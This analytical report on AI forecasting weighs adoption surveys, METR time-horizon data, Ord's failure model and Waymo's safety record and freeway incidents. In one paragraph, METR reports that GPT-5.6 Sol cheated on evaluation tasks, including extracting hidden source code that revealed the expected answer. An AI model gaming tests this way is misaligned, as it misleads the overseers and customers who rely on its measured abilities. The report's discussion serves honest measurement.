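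Only figures from after the change show a trend. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that the share rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026. Businesses had predicted this fairly well. From December to May, 20 to 23% expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) uses the Bureau's October figures to show that large firms are well ahead.

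Other sources give very different numbers, partly because they measure different things. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers are not a random sample of firms. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Gallup surveyed employees for *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), McKinsey asked companies about profits.

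| What the source counts | Source and date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | Census data in Kent Applied, autumn 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same, for firms with at least 250 employees | Census data in Willison, October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Businesses that paid for an AI product | FRED Blog, September 2026 | More than half |
| Firms that actively use AI, according to executives | Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | 69% |
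| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | 53% |
| US employees who use AI at work daily | Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | 16% |
| Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | McKinsey, August 2026 | 37% |

A forecaster could call AI adoption a quarter complete or more than two-thirds complete, depending on which row of the table they chose. But the figures for depth of use are low. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. McKinsey's 37% was no higher than a year earlier.

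These results fit the view that firms adopt a tool long before they reorganise around it. They are weaker evidence about the newest systems, because most of the three years the executives described had passed before agents could do long tasks.

Consumers have moved much faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and by 2026, about four years after its release, more than a billion people were using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor object in their newsletter that early users were often just curious, and that a year later ChatGPT had only 200 million users. The later growth suggests the slowdown didn't last, although the billion includes users of other companies' chatbots.

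Narayanan and Kapoor also say that people confuse having access to AI with using it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

Later events count against their argument, despite that striking figure. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began to choose between quick and thinking models automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. Habit had mattered less than the need to pick a model from a menu, and OpenAI could remove that obstacle for every user at once, whereas no electricity company could have rearranged all its customers' factories overnight.

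### A product that fails and a product that spreads slowly

The engineers' case and the adoption case both lead to later dates for transformative AI, so evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. The engineers say the product doesn't work well enough yet. Narayanan, Kapoor and Brooks say even a working product spreads slowly, though all three also accept much of the engineers' case.

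We can't estimate how often AI agents fail from the slow move to IPv6. Nor can we use the years Tesla spent on each nine of reliability to estimate how long a laundry would take to buy a working towel robot.

Low use is harder to interpret because it fits both explanations. About three-quarters of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they hadn't used AI in the past two weeks. Some may not have tried it, and others may have tried it and found too many mistakes. Narayanan raises the second possibility himself in his keynote. We could tell the explanations apart by watching how quickly use rises after a product gains a nine of reliability. It should rise soon afterwards if mistakes were the main obstacle, but slowly if habits and rules were.

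A forecaster who accepts both cases can't simply add the engineering delay to the adoption delay. The common estimate that electricity took 40 years to pay off starts from the first power stations, so it already includes the work of making electricity cheap. Adding another decade for engineering would count that work twice.

The delays can also overlap. Suppose the towel robot takes eight years to become dependable and laundries need 15 years to reorganise around it. If they start in year five, when the robot is good enough for white towels, the whole process takes 20 years instead of 23.

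### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

An AI agent might be able to redesign the office that adopts it, which an electric motor couldn't do for a factory. It could write code to connect a model to a company's old databases, or interview staff and write down what they know. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, has yet to hear a good reason why AI couldn't do any particular thing people do, including managing other AIs. If a model lacks a skill, a company can pay people to record themselves at work and train the next model on the recordings.

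On this view, AI can do much of the work of adoption itself. Firms that refuse to change could also lose customers to new firms that organise themselves around AI from the start, much as new factories made the most of electricity.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the obstacles lie outside AI systems, so better AI doesn't remove them. Their usual example is medicine. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years, and a regulator has to accept the results.

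AI could make adoption much faster and still leave it taking years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry would normally take 20 years to adopt a technology. It spends 12 of them on technical integration, training and reorganisation, and eight on trials, permits and negotiations that AI can't speed up, with no overlap between the steps. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, adoption takes 1.2 + 8 = 9.2 years. If AI makes it a hundred times faster, adoption still takes about 8.1 years.

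So AI could cut the delay by more than half and still leave most of a decade. The disagreement is mainly about how much of the delay AI can't shorten, which varies greatly between industries. A software company needs almost nobody's permission to use AI for its own programming, while a company that makes heart valves needs a great deal of permission.

People can also change the part that AI can't. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask whether computer simulation could replace some drug testing, and how regulators could work faster. If AI produces a large backlog of promising drugs, patients and companies will probably press for such reforms. But political pressure can also slow adoption. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars and bans on legal advice from AI, and more rules like these would make the eight years longer.

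## The case that the delay is short

Some forecasters accept that a demonstration is a long way from a product, yet expect AI agents to cover the distance within a few years. They think cars were an unusually hard place to start, and that agents are improving faster than Karpathy's years at Tesla would lead anyone to expect. (Others think AI companies can do without products, because they can use their agents themselves.)

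### Patel's objections to the comparison with cars

In his 2025 conversation with Karpathy, Patel suggested four ways that office work differs from driving. One was that general models already have perception and common sense, but Karpathy thought these were still too patchy to rely on.

Another was speed. A car has to react in a fraction of a second, which limits the size of its model. Patel guessed that driving models have tens of millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), far fewer than a large language model. An agent drafting a contract can take ten minutes. Karpathy roughly agreed, but he expected response times to matter somewhat for office work too, once companies have to serve a huge number of agents at once.

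Karpathy agreed most fully with Patel's point that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. He called bits "a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world" and expected software to spread much faster for this reason. The concession matters because he blamed cost for much of the slow spread of driverless cars, saying Waymo had so few because they weren't yet profitable. But cheap copies don't make a model more dependable, so they do more to shorten diffusion than to shorten the march of nines.

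The last difference was how much harm a failure can do, since a mistake in most office tasks can't kill anyone. Karpathy answered with his point about production code. He even called software engineering a much harder problem than driving in some ways, since driving is only one of thousands of things people do.

The variety of software jobs is also a reason to expect a shorter delay. A company can give an agent the jobs where a mistake wastes only a few minutes, keep the dangerous ones for its staff, and hand over more of them as agents improve. A driverless car can't postpone the difficult junctions on its route. So even if the hardest software jobs require as much reliability as driving, many useful products could arrive long before agents can do those jobs.

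Karpathy had one more reason for caution, which none of the four objections addresses. Self-driving companies also had to deal with law, insurance and public hostility, and he expects office agents to face hostility like that of the people who put traffic cones on Waymo's cars.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger thezvi objects to Karpathy's forecast that agents would need about a decade to work like a hired employee, a figure Karpathy got by averaging his intuitions from 15 years in the field. To thezvi a decade "seems like an eternity", though less so if Karpathy meant full AGI. Thezvi argues that investment has grown enormously and that AI already speeds up AI research, so the years from 2025 to 2035 shouldn't look like the previous ten. He also thinks new abilities tend to come quickly once the groundwork for them exists.

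If thezvi is right about acceleration, Karpathy's experience is a poor guide to the length of the delay, even if he remembers it accurately. Whether thezvi is right depends on how fast agents are improving, which can be measured.

### How METR times tasks and fits the curve

The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate. To measure a task's length, METR hires people with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and asks them to do it as quickly as they can. For most tasks, METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average.

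These people come to each task without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Somebody already familiar with the code might need less. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR runs each agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

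*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *T* is the 50% horizon (the task length at which *p* is one half), and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

When Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, the best models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives more recent values from METR's data file. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and the last column is the 80% horizon divided by the 50% horizon.

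| Model and release date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) | 0.23 |
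| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 0.18 |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR's staff published on 20 November 2026, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

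That is a little faster than earlier estimates of the recent trend. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole period since 2019 and 130.8 days since 2023. Seven months for the long-run pace and four months for the recent one are close enough for the calculations below.

### How far to trust the horizons

Estimates of the doubling time are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. In its January task suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At the recent pace, an error of that size would shift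 a forecast by about five months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

Cheating is a bigger problem for the newest models. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. According to Metavert, the model's 50% horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. The lowest figure is the most relevant to someone deciding whether to depend on an agent, since a customer can't use work that only looks finished.

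METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without this assumption and found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

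The best models crossed most of that easy stretch in 2024, so some of that year's progress was easier than it looked. But the horizon kept growing afterwards, from about 50 minutes in early 2025 to 17.4 hours in April 2026, doubling about every three months. Even if the true figure for April is 8.5 hours, the bottom of its range, the horizon doubled about every four months.

### Ord's model of failure

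A 50% success rate is far too low for most products. To get from the 50% horizon to higher success rates, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposes that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. Its chance of success then halves with each further *T* of task length:

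*p*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would complete a quarter of 20-hour tasks and an eighth of 30-hour tasks. This calculation uses the earlier formula for compounding errors, but measures task length in minutes of human work instead of steps.

Solving for *t* gives *t* = *T* log₂(1/*p*), the length of the longest task the agent can do at success rate *p*. The 80% horizon is 0.32*T*, the 90% horizon is 0.15*T*, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145*T*. For the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which has a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours, the formula predicts 99% success on tasks of about 15 minutes.

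The cost of each further nine follows in three steps:

1. Call the failure rate *f*, so that *p* = 1 − *f*. When *f* is small, log₂(1/*p*) is almost exactly *f*/0.69, because the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69.
2. An agent that fails at a rate *f* on tasks of length *t* must therefore have a 50% horizon of about *T* = 0.69*t*/*f*.
3. If *t* stays the same and *f* falls tenfold, *T* has to rise tenfold. Since 10 is about 2^3.3, that takes 3.3 doublings.

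So each extra nine of reliability beyond 99% takes about 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and about 23 months if it doubles every seven. The table applies this to a task that takes a person one hour. The waits in each row are counted from the row above.

| Success rate on a one-hour task | 50% horizon needed | Wait at four months per doubling | Wait at seven months per doubling |
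|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | | |
| 90% | 6.6 hours | 11 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 69 hours | 14 months | 24 months |
| 99.9% | 693 hours | 13 months | 23 months |

Karpathy also described each nine of reliability as taking a constant amount of time, so the two sides agree on that pattern and differ on how long each nine takes. Each one took his team 20 to 30 months. Ord's model gives about half that at the recent pace of progress, but 23 months at the long-run pace, which is within Karpathy's range.

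The more important difference may be how many products benefit. Karpathy's team spent its five years making one product more reliable. If a general model's horizon grows tenfold on every kind of task, every product built on it gains a nine of reliability at about the same time, and the companies that rent the model don't have to do that work themselves.

Even if each nine takes the same amount of time, however, it may take more effort than the last. AI companies have been increasing their spending to keep the horizon doubling, and Patel said that the build-out then under way would multiply the world's available computing power by ten in a year or two. Each nine will take longer if that growth slows and nothing replaces it, but could take less time if AI speeds up AI research, as thezvi expects.

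### Does the model fit METR's measurements?

In Ord's model, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The six recent models in the table have ratios from 0.10 to 0.23, all below this prediction. The confidence intervals are wide, but chance is unlikely to make every ratio too low. Agents fail at short tasks more often than Ord's model predicts from their 50% horizons.

Tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for an agent. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ord's model gives every task in that range nearly the same chance of success.

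Fithian's result supports the same conclusion. In his analysis, agents find a 30-minute task almost as difficult as a 2-minute one. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, they would be about 15 times as likely to fail the longer task when failures are rare. Cutting a half-hour job into short pieces may therefore improve reliability much less than the constant-risk model predicts.

How this changes the number of doublings needed for each nine of reliability depends on what happens at success rates that nobody has measured properly. If METR's logistic curve stays accurate at these rates, and the ratio is 0.17, which is typical of the table, then *β* is about 0.78 and each nine takes about 4.2 doublings instead of 3.3. That comes to 17 months at the recent pace and 29 at the long-run pace, which is close to Karpathy's experience at Tesla.

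The logistic curve could be too pessimistic. If some tasks are simply riskier than others, and Ord's model holds for each kind separately, the 80% horizon comes out lower than he predicts, but each nine still costs about 3.3 doublings once failures are rare. Uneven difficulty can also help the user, as it did with the towel robot that failed only on dark towels. A company that learns which jobs its agent always fails can keep those jobs for people. (Repeated runs of the same task show how far this is possible.)

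Both calculations could also be too optimistic. If one job in a hundred lacks information that the agent can't get, the agent won't succeed on more than 99% of that mix of jobs, however many doublings there are. The business would have to change those jobs so that the agent has the information it needs, and that kind of work slowed Google's eye-screening system in Thailand.

The length of the delay depends on the choice of curve. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, would need a 50% horizon of 69 hours on Ord's model, and about 350 hours on the logistic curve, to complete one-hour tasks 99% of the time. If horizons double every four months, agents would reach that level in about three months on Ord's model and about a year on the logistic curve. Both delays are short compared with Brooks's, which he measures in decades, but the calculation applies only to tasks like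 METR's.

### Clean tasks and ordinary work

Most jobs are messier than METR's self-contained, automatically scored tasks. METR found that agents did worse on its own messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. A colleague might refuse to merge code that passes every test.

The gap may persist because of how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for success, so it works best where a program can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test of this kind of work from the November update, in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers judged none of the designs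 useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR called "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for its employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, so weak benchmark performance can't fully explain the failures.

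In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap by comparing METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. His numbers imply that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes. METR hadn't measured these models, so he extrapolated their horizons from other benchmark scores, which makes the ratios rough.

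A 33-fold gap would still allow a short delay if AI performance improved as fast on real work as on the benchmark. Thirty-three is about five doublings, so performance on ordinary work would trail performance on METR's tasks by about 20 months at the recent pace, or just under three years at the long-run pace. A forecaster could add that delay to a predicted date and still expect dependable agents well before 2035.

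Naam's stronger objection concerns the growth rate, which matters much more. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, the gap will widen every month, and forecasts that assume a doubling every four months on real work will be far too early.

On such work the doubling time would be longer, and each nine of reliability would take proportionally longer. But June to October covers only about one doubling on METR's trend, and staff may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. A year or two of such data would be much better evidence than four months.

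## Whether self-driving cars are a guide to other fields

Engineers who expect long delays usually cite self-driving cars as evidence, and Karpathy's figure of roughly two years for each added nine of reliability comes from his time working on them. No other machine-learning product has such a long public record, which now includes both decades of delay and a working service. People who expect rapid progress can therefore cite it too.

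### From a truck in Pittsburgh to half a million rides a week

Karpathy traces the first demonstrations to 1986, when a truck at Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads. A year later, Brooks attended a talk about a car built by Ernst Dickmanns's team that had driven itself on a freeway outside Munich. Both vehicles drove in far simpler conditions than those on a city street.

In 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars through mock city streets on a closed air base. Six of the 11 finalists finished, and Carnegie Mellon's team won. Brooks thinks this was when people began to see such cars as practical. Google started its own project two years later, and in 2012 Brooks rode in one of its cars onto Highway 101 and safely back to the office. In 2015 a blind man rode alone in a Google car in Austin, Texas. Waymo opened a driverless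 service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to CBS News.

Several rivals spent billions of dollars and gave up. Uber sold its self-driving unit, and Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed, closed in 2022. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was once worth $30 billion and had about 400 cars in San Francisco in 2023. That October, a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise lost its permits to carry passengers and to test without a human operator, according to a California Assembly analysis. General Motors ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024.

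Waymo kept growing. The table draws on eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) and Sataua's *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (2026).

| Date | Waymo rides per week | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | eWeek |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | eWeek |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 | Waymo |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 | Sataua |

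Weekly rides grew 25-fold in the first 23 months and roughly doubled in the next 19. Anyone extending the early trend would have expected a million rides a week by early 2026.

Waymo had 4,488 cars in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). It began the year in five cities. By November it was operating in 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), or 15, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

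### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers would have been over the same distance. The comparison has four steps:

1. Waymo counts its own injury crashes from the reports that companies must send to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. A crash counts if anybody was hurt, inside the car or outside it, whoever was at fault.
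2. For human drivers, it takes police crash records and official mileage estimates from the same counties. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
3. It raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people never report to the police.
4. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas.

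Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo has 0.67. Over 271.3 million miles, that comes to about 1,023 crashes expected for human drivers and about 182 actual crashes for Waymo.

The third step is open to question because it rests on a national estimate, and reporting may differ between cities. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's own researchers did the analysis, using a method that Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published in a journal, and the company releases the data so that others can repeat it.

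The percentage also depends on how often human drivers crash in each place. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86.

"Human drivers" here includes drunk people and people in old cars with few safety features. A sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo has no mileage figures for sober drivers, but a study of insurance claims with the insurer Swiss Re did compare Waymo with newer cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

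In Sataua's article, Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raises another problem. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles were driven by versions that no longer exist. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped.

The comparison also counts only crashes. A car that blocks an ambulance or drives through a construction site without hitting anything doesn't affect the 82%. So the figure is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the streets they use, but it doesn't measure how often they do something a competent driver wouldn't.

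### Why the miles can't yet settle the question of deaths

A 2016 study from RAND, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they are as safe as people. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The rule of three gives the distance *n* that a fleet must drive without a death to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence:

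*n* ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

When Kalra and Paddock did their study, Google had 55 self-driving cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. Even 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years to demonstrate their safety. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

Waymo released its cars anyway, relying on simulation and other tests, and they now accumulate the miles by carrying customers. At four million miles a week, the fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months.

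Waymo's total mileage through June almost exactly matches RAND's number, but it doesn't show parity with human drivers, because that number applies only if nobody has died. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco crashed into a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. The Waymo wasn't at fault, but the death counts because national death rates include blameless vehicles too. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. The national rate also includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles, so it isn't the right benchmark for city streets. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths.

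It is harder still to show that self-driving cars are somewhat safer than people. Kalra and Paddock found that if the cars' true death rate is 20% lower, a fleet must drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing this. Waymo would need more than 50 years to drive that far at its present pace. The required distance falls quickly as the difference in death rates grows. If Waymo's cars cut deaths by 80%, about as much as they cut injury crashes, 580 million miles would give it an 87% chance of showing that they are safer than people. Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027.

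Injuries are much more common than deaths, so it takes less driving to detect a change in their rate. RAND calculated that 161 million miles are enough to detect a 20% improvement in reported injuries, and Waymo has driven more than that.

### The closed lanes of November 2026

Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, after years of driving on them without passengers. The service has since repeatedly failed to handle lanes or ramps that workers have closed.

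In May 2026 Waymo suspended freeway rides in several cities because of trouble in construction zones, SFist (2026) reported. A day earlier it had suspended all service in four southern cities because of extreme weather, after some cars drove into floodwater. In June it issued a recall after cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into work zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Potter puts the number of such entries at more than a dozen. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

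Eight more cars or groups of cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into the same closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The company updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). That same day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 9 November, Waymos entered coned-off lanes three more times.

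On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, and on 19 November it recalled its whole fleet. When Rivers reported on the recall on 30 November, Waymo had no final fix and was keeping the cars off freeways. Nobody was hurt in any of these incidents, and the cars hit nothing.

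From October to the second week of November, Waymo's cars had 11 such incidents in about 23 million miles of driving on all roads, or roughly one per two million miles. The rate per freeway mile must be higher, but Waymo's freeway mileage isn't known. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would take about 150 years to drive two million miles. A situation this rare would probably never come up in a demonstration, but a fleet of thousands of cars encounters it every week.

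The episode also shows that the first fix doesn't always last, so the simple long-tail model is too optimistic on this point. Waymo had known about the problem with closed lanes since at least May, but neither its summer changes nor its November update was enough. One likely reason is that cones, signs, barriers and trucks can mark a closed lane in countless arrangements, some of them put out carelessly at night, so closed lanes have a long tail of their own.

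Waymo's cars have had similar trouble with school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating whether a 2025 software update failed to stop the cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after the update.

But some fixes work. Waymo's other November recall concerned a car that was obeying a police officer's hand signals and had a collision after something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had updated its whole fleet before it filed the recall.

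### What remote staff do

When a Waymo car meets something its software can't interpret, it can send a question to a person, who sees its camera feeds and a 3D picture of its surroundings. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of an unusual row of cones, where the person tells the car which lane the cones close. In harder cases the person can tell the car to use a certain lane or propose a path for it. Waymo says the car can reject any of this advice and stays in control of the driving. If the car remains stuck, someone has to go and get it.

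Remote assistance is limited because it begins only when a car's software detects a problem, and the recall notice describes cars that failed to recognise the lane closures properly. It therefore depends on what Rabanser and colleagues call predictability.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. That is too few to drive all the cars remotely. Even if the staff on duty were always busy, they would have less than two minutes for each ride, while a taxi driver is needed for the whole ride.

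These averages don't show how often the cars request help. They could reflect long exchanges on one ride in ten or quick ones on nearly every ride. Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving companies for the number, and all refused, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report also describes a remote worker giving a Waymo wrong information, after which the car illegally passed a school bus, so the software doesn't always catch bad advice.

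Help from a distance can also come too slowly. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer had to get in and move the car. During a blackout in San Francisco, so many cars sent requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that some had to wait and held up traffic. Seventy people can support 3,000 cars only when few of the cars need help at the same time.

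### Is a car driverless if it can phone someone?

Brooks says Waymo's service isn't what companies promised. He counts three groups of people who support a ride: customer agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who give the cars commands, and gig workers who come out to do things like shut a door that someone left open. He calls the result "watered down", although he agreed to count it when judging his own predictions.

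Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, makes a more technical objection. He argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a person who tells a car what colour a traffic light is has done part of the driving. On the industry's standard scale, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5, a Level 2 car needs constant human supervision and a Level 4 car drives itself within set limits. On Koopman's account, a Waymo that gets such help arguably drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds and then returns to Level 4.

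The newsletter Changing Lanes compares the remote staff to air traffic controllers, who guide planes without flying them. Waymo cites an independent audit that found that its cars are autonomous by the industry's standards.

Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of a word, and the right answer depends on what someone wants to forecast. Each call for help counts against the claim that AI can drive as well as a person in every situation. But a taxi service that needs only one remote worker for 43 cars still makes a very large saving in labour, though cleaners, mechanics and roadside crews reduce it. Koopman himself thinks that the car and its remote helper should be judged together on safety. Waymo's crash figures do this, since they include every driverless mile, with or without help.

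An office agent could use the same arrangement more easily, since it can put a difficult invoice aside until someone has time to look at it.

### Which of the causes recur elsewhere

In any field, a system that handles millions of jobs will meet situations that its makers never tested, and Waymo's experience suggests that some of the resulting failures will recur after a fix. Copies of the same software also share its faults. Three Waymos entered the same closed lane on the same night, which three human drivers would be unlikely to do. Similarly, an office agent that misreads one kind of contract will misread it for every customer. But the supplier can also correct or withdraw every copy at once, as Waymo did with freeway rides.

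Failure can also do serious harm in some other work, such as surgery or running a power grid, but self-driving cars face an unusually high standard because people drive so safely. Kalra and Paddock's figures imply one death per 92 million miles and one reported injury per 1.3 million. People who process invoices or write software make mistakes far more often, so an agent could match them with many fewer nines of reliability than a car needs.

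Other causes of the delay are specific to cars. Waymo has to buy each vehicle, fit it with sensors and find somewhere to charge and clean it. It also has to get permission one area at a time. California's DMV approved a larger territory, including San Diego and Sacramento, on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. The California Public Utilities Commission then had to approve the safety plan, which it did on 14 August 2026 (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). A company that sells a coding agent needs neither approval and can launch in both cities at once.

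In some ways, though, driving was an easy place to start. It is one task with a few controls, human drivers provide plenty of examples, and a crash is easy to recognise. A sceptic can therefore argue that if AI were close to doing almost any job, it would have mastered driving by now. This is a fair reply to the claim that today's AI can do everything a person can, but it has less force against a forecast that AI will automate office work first, given Patel's points about speed and model size.

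### A 40-year delay or a late success

The length of the delay depends on which demonstration starts the clock.

| Starting point | Years to Waymo's public driverless service (2020) | Years to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Munich freeway car, 1987 | 33 | 39 |
| DARPA Urban Challenge, 2007 | 13 | 19 |
| Brooks's ride in a Google car, 2012 | 8 | 14 |

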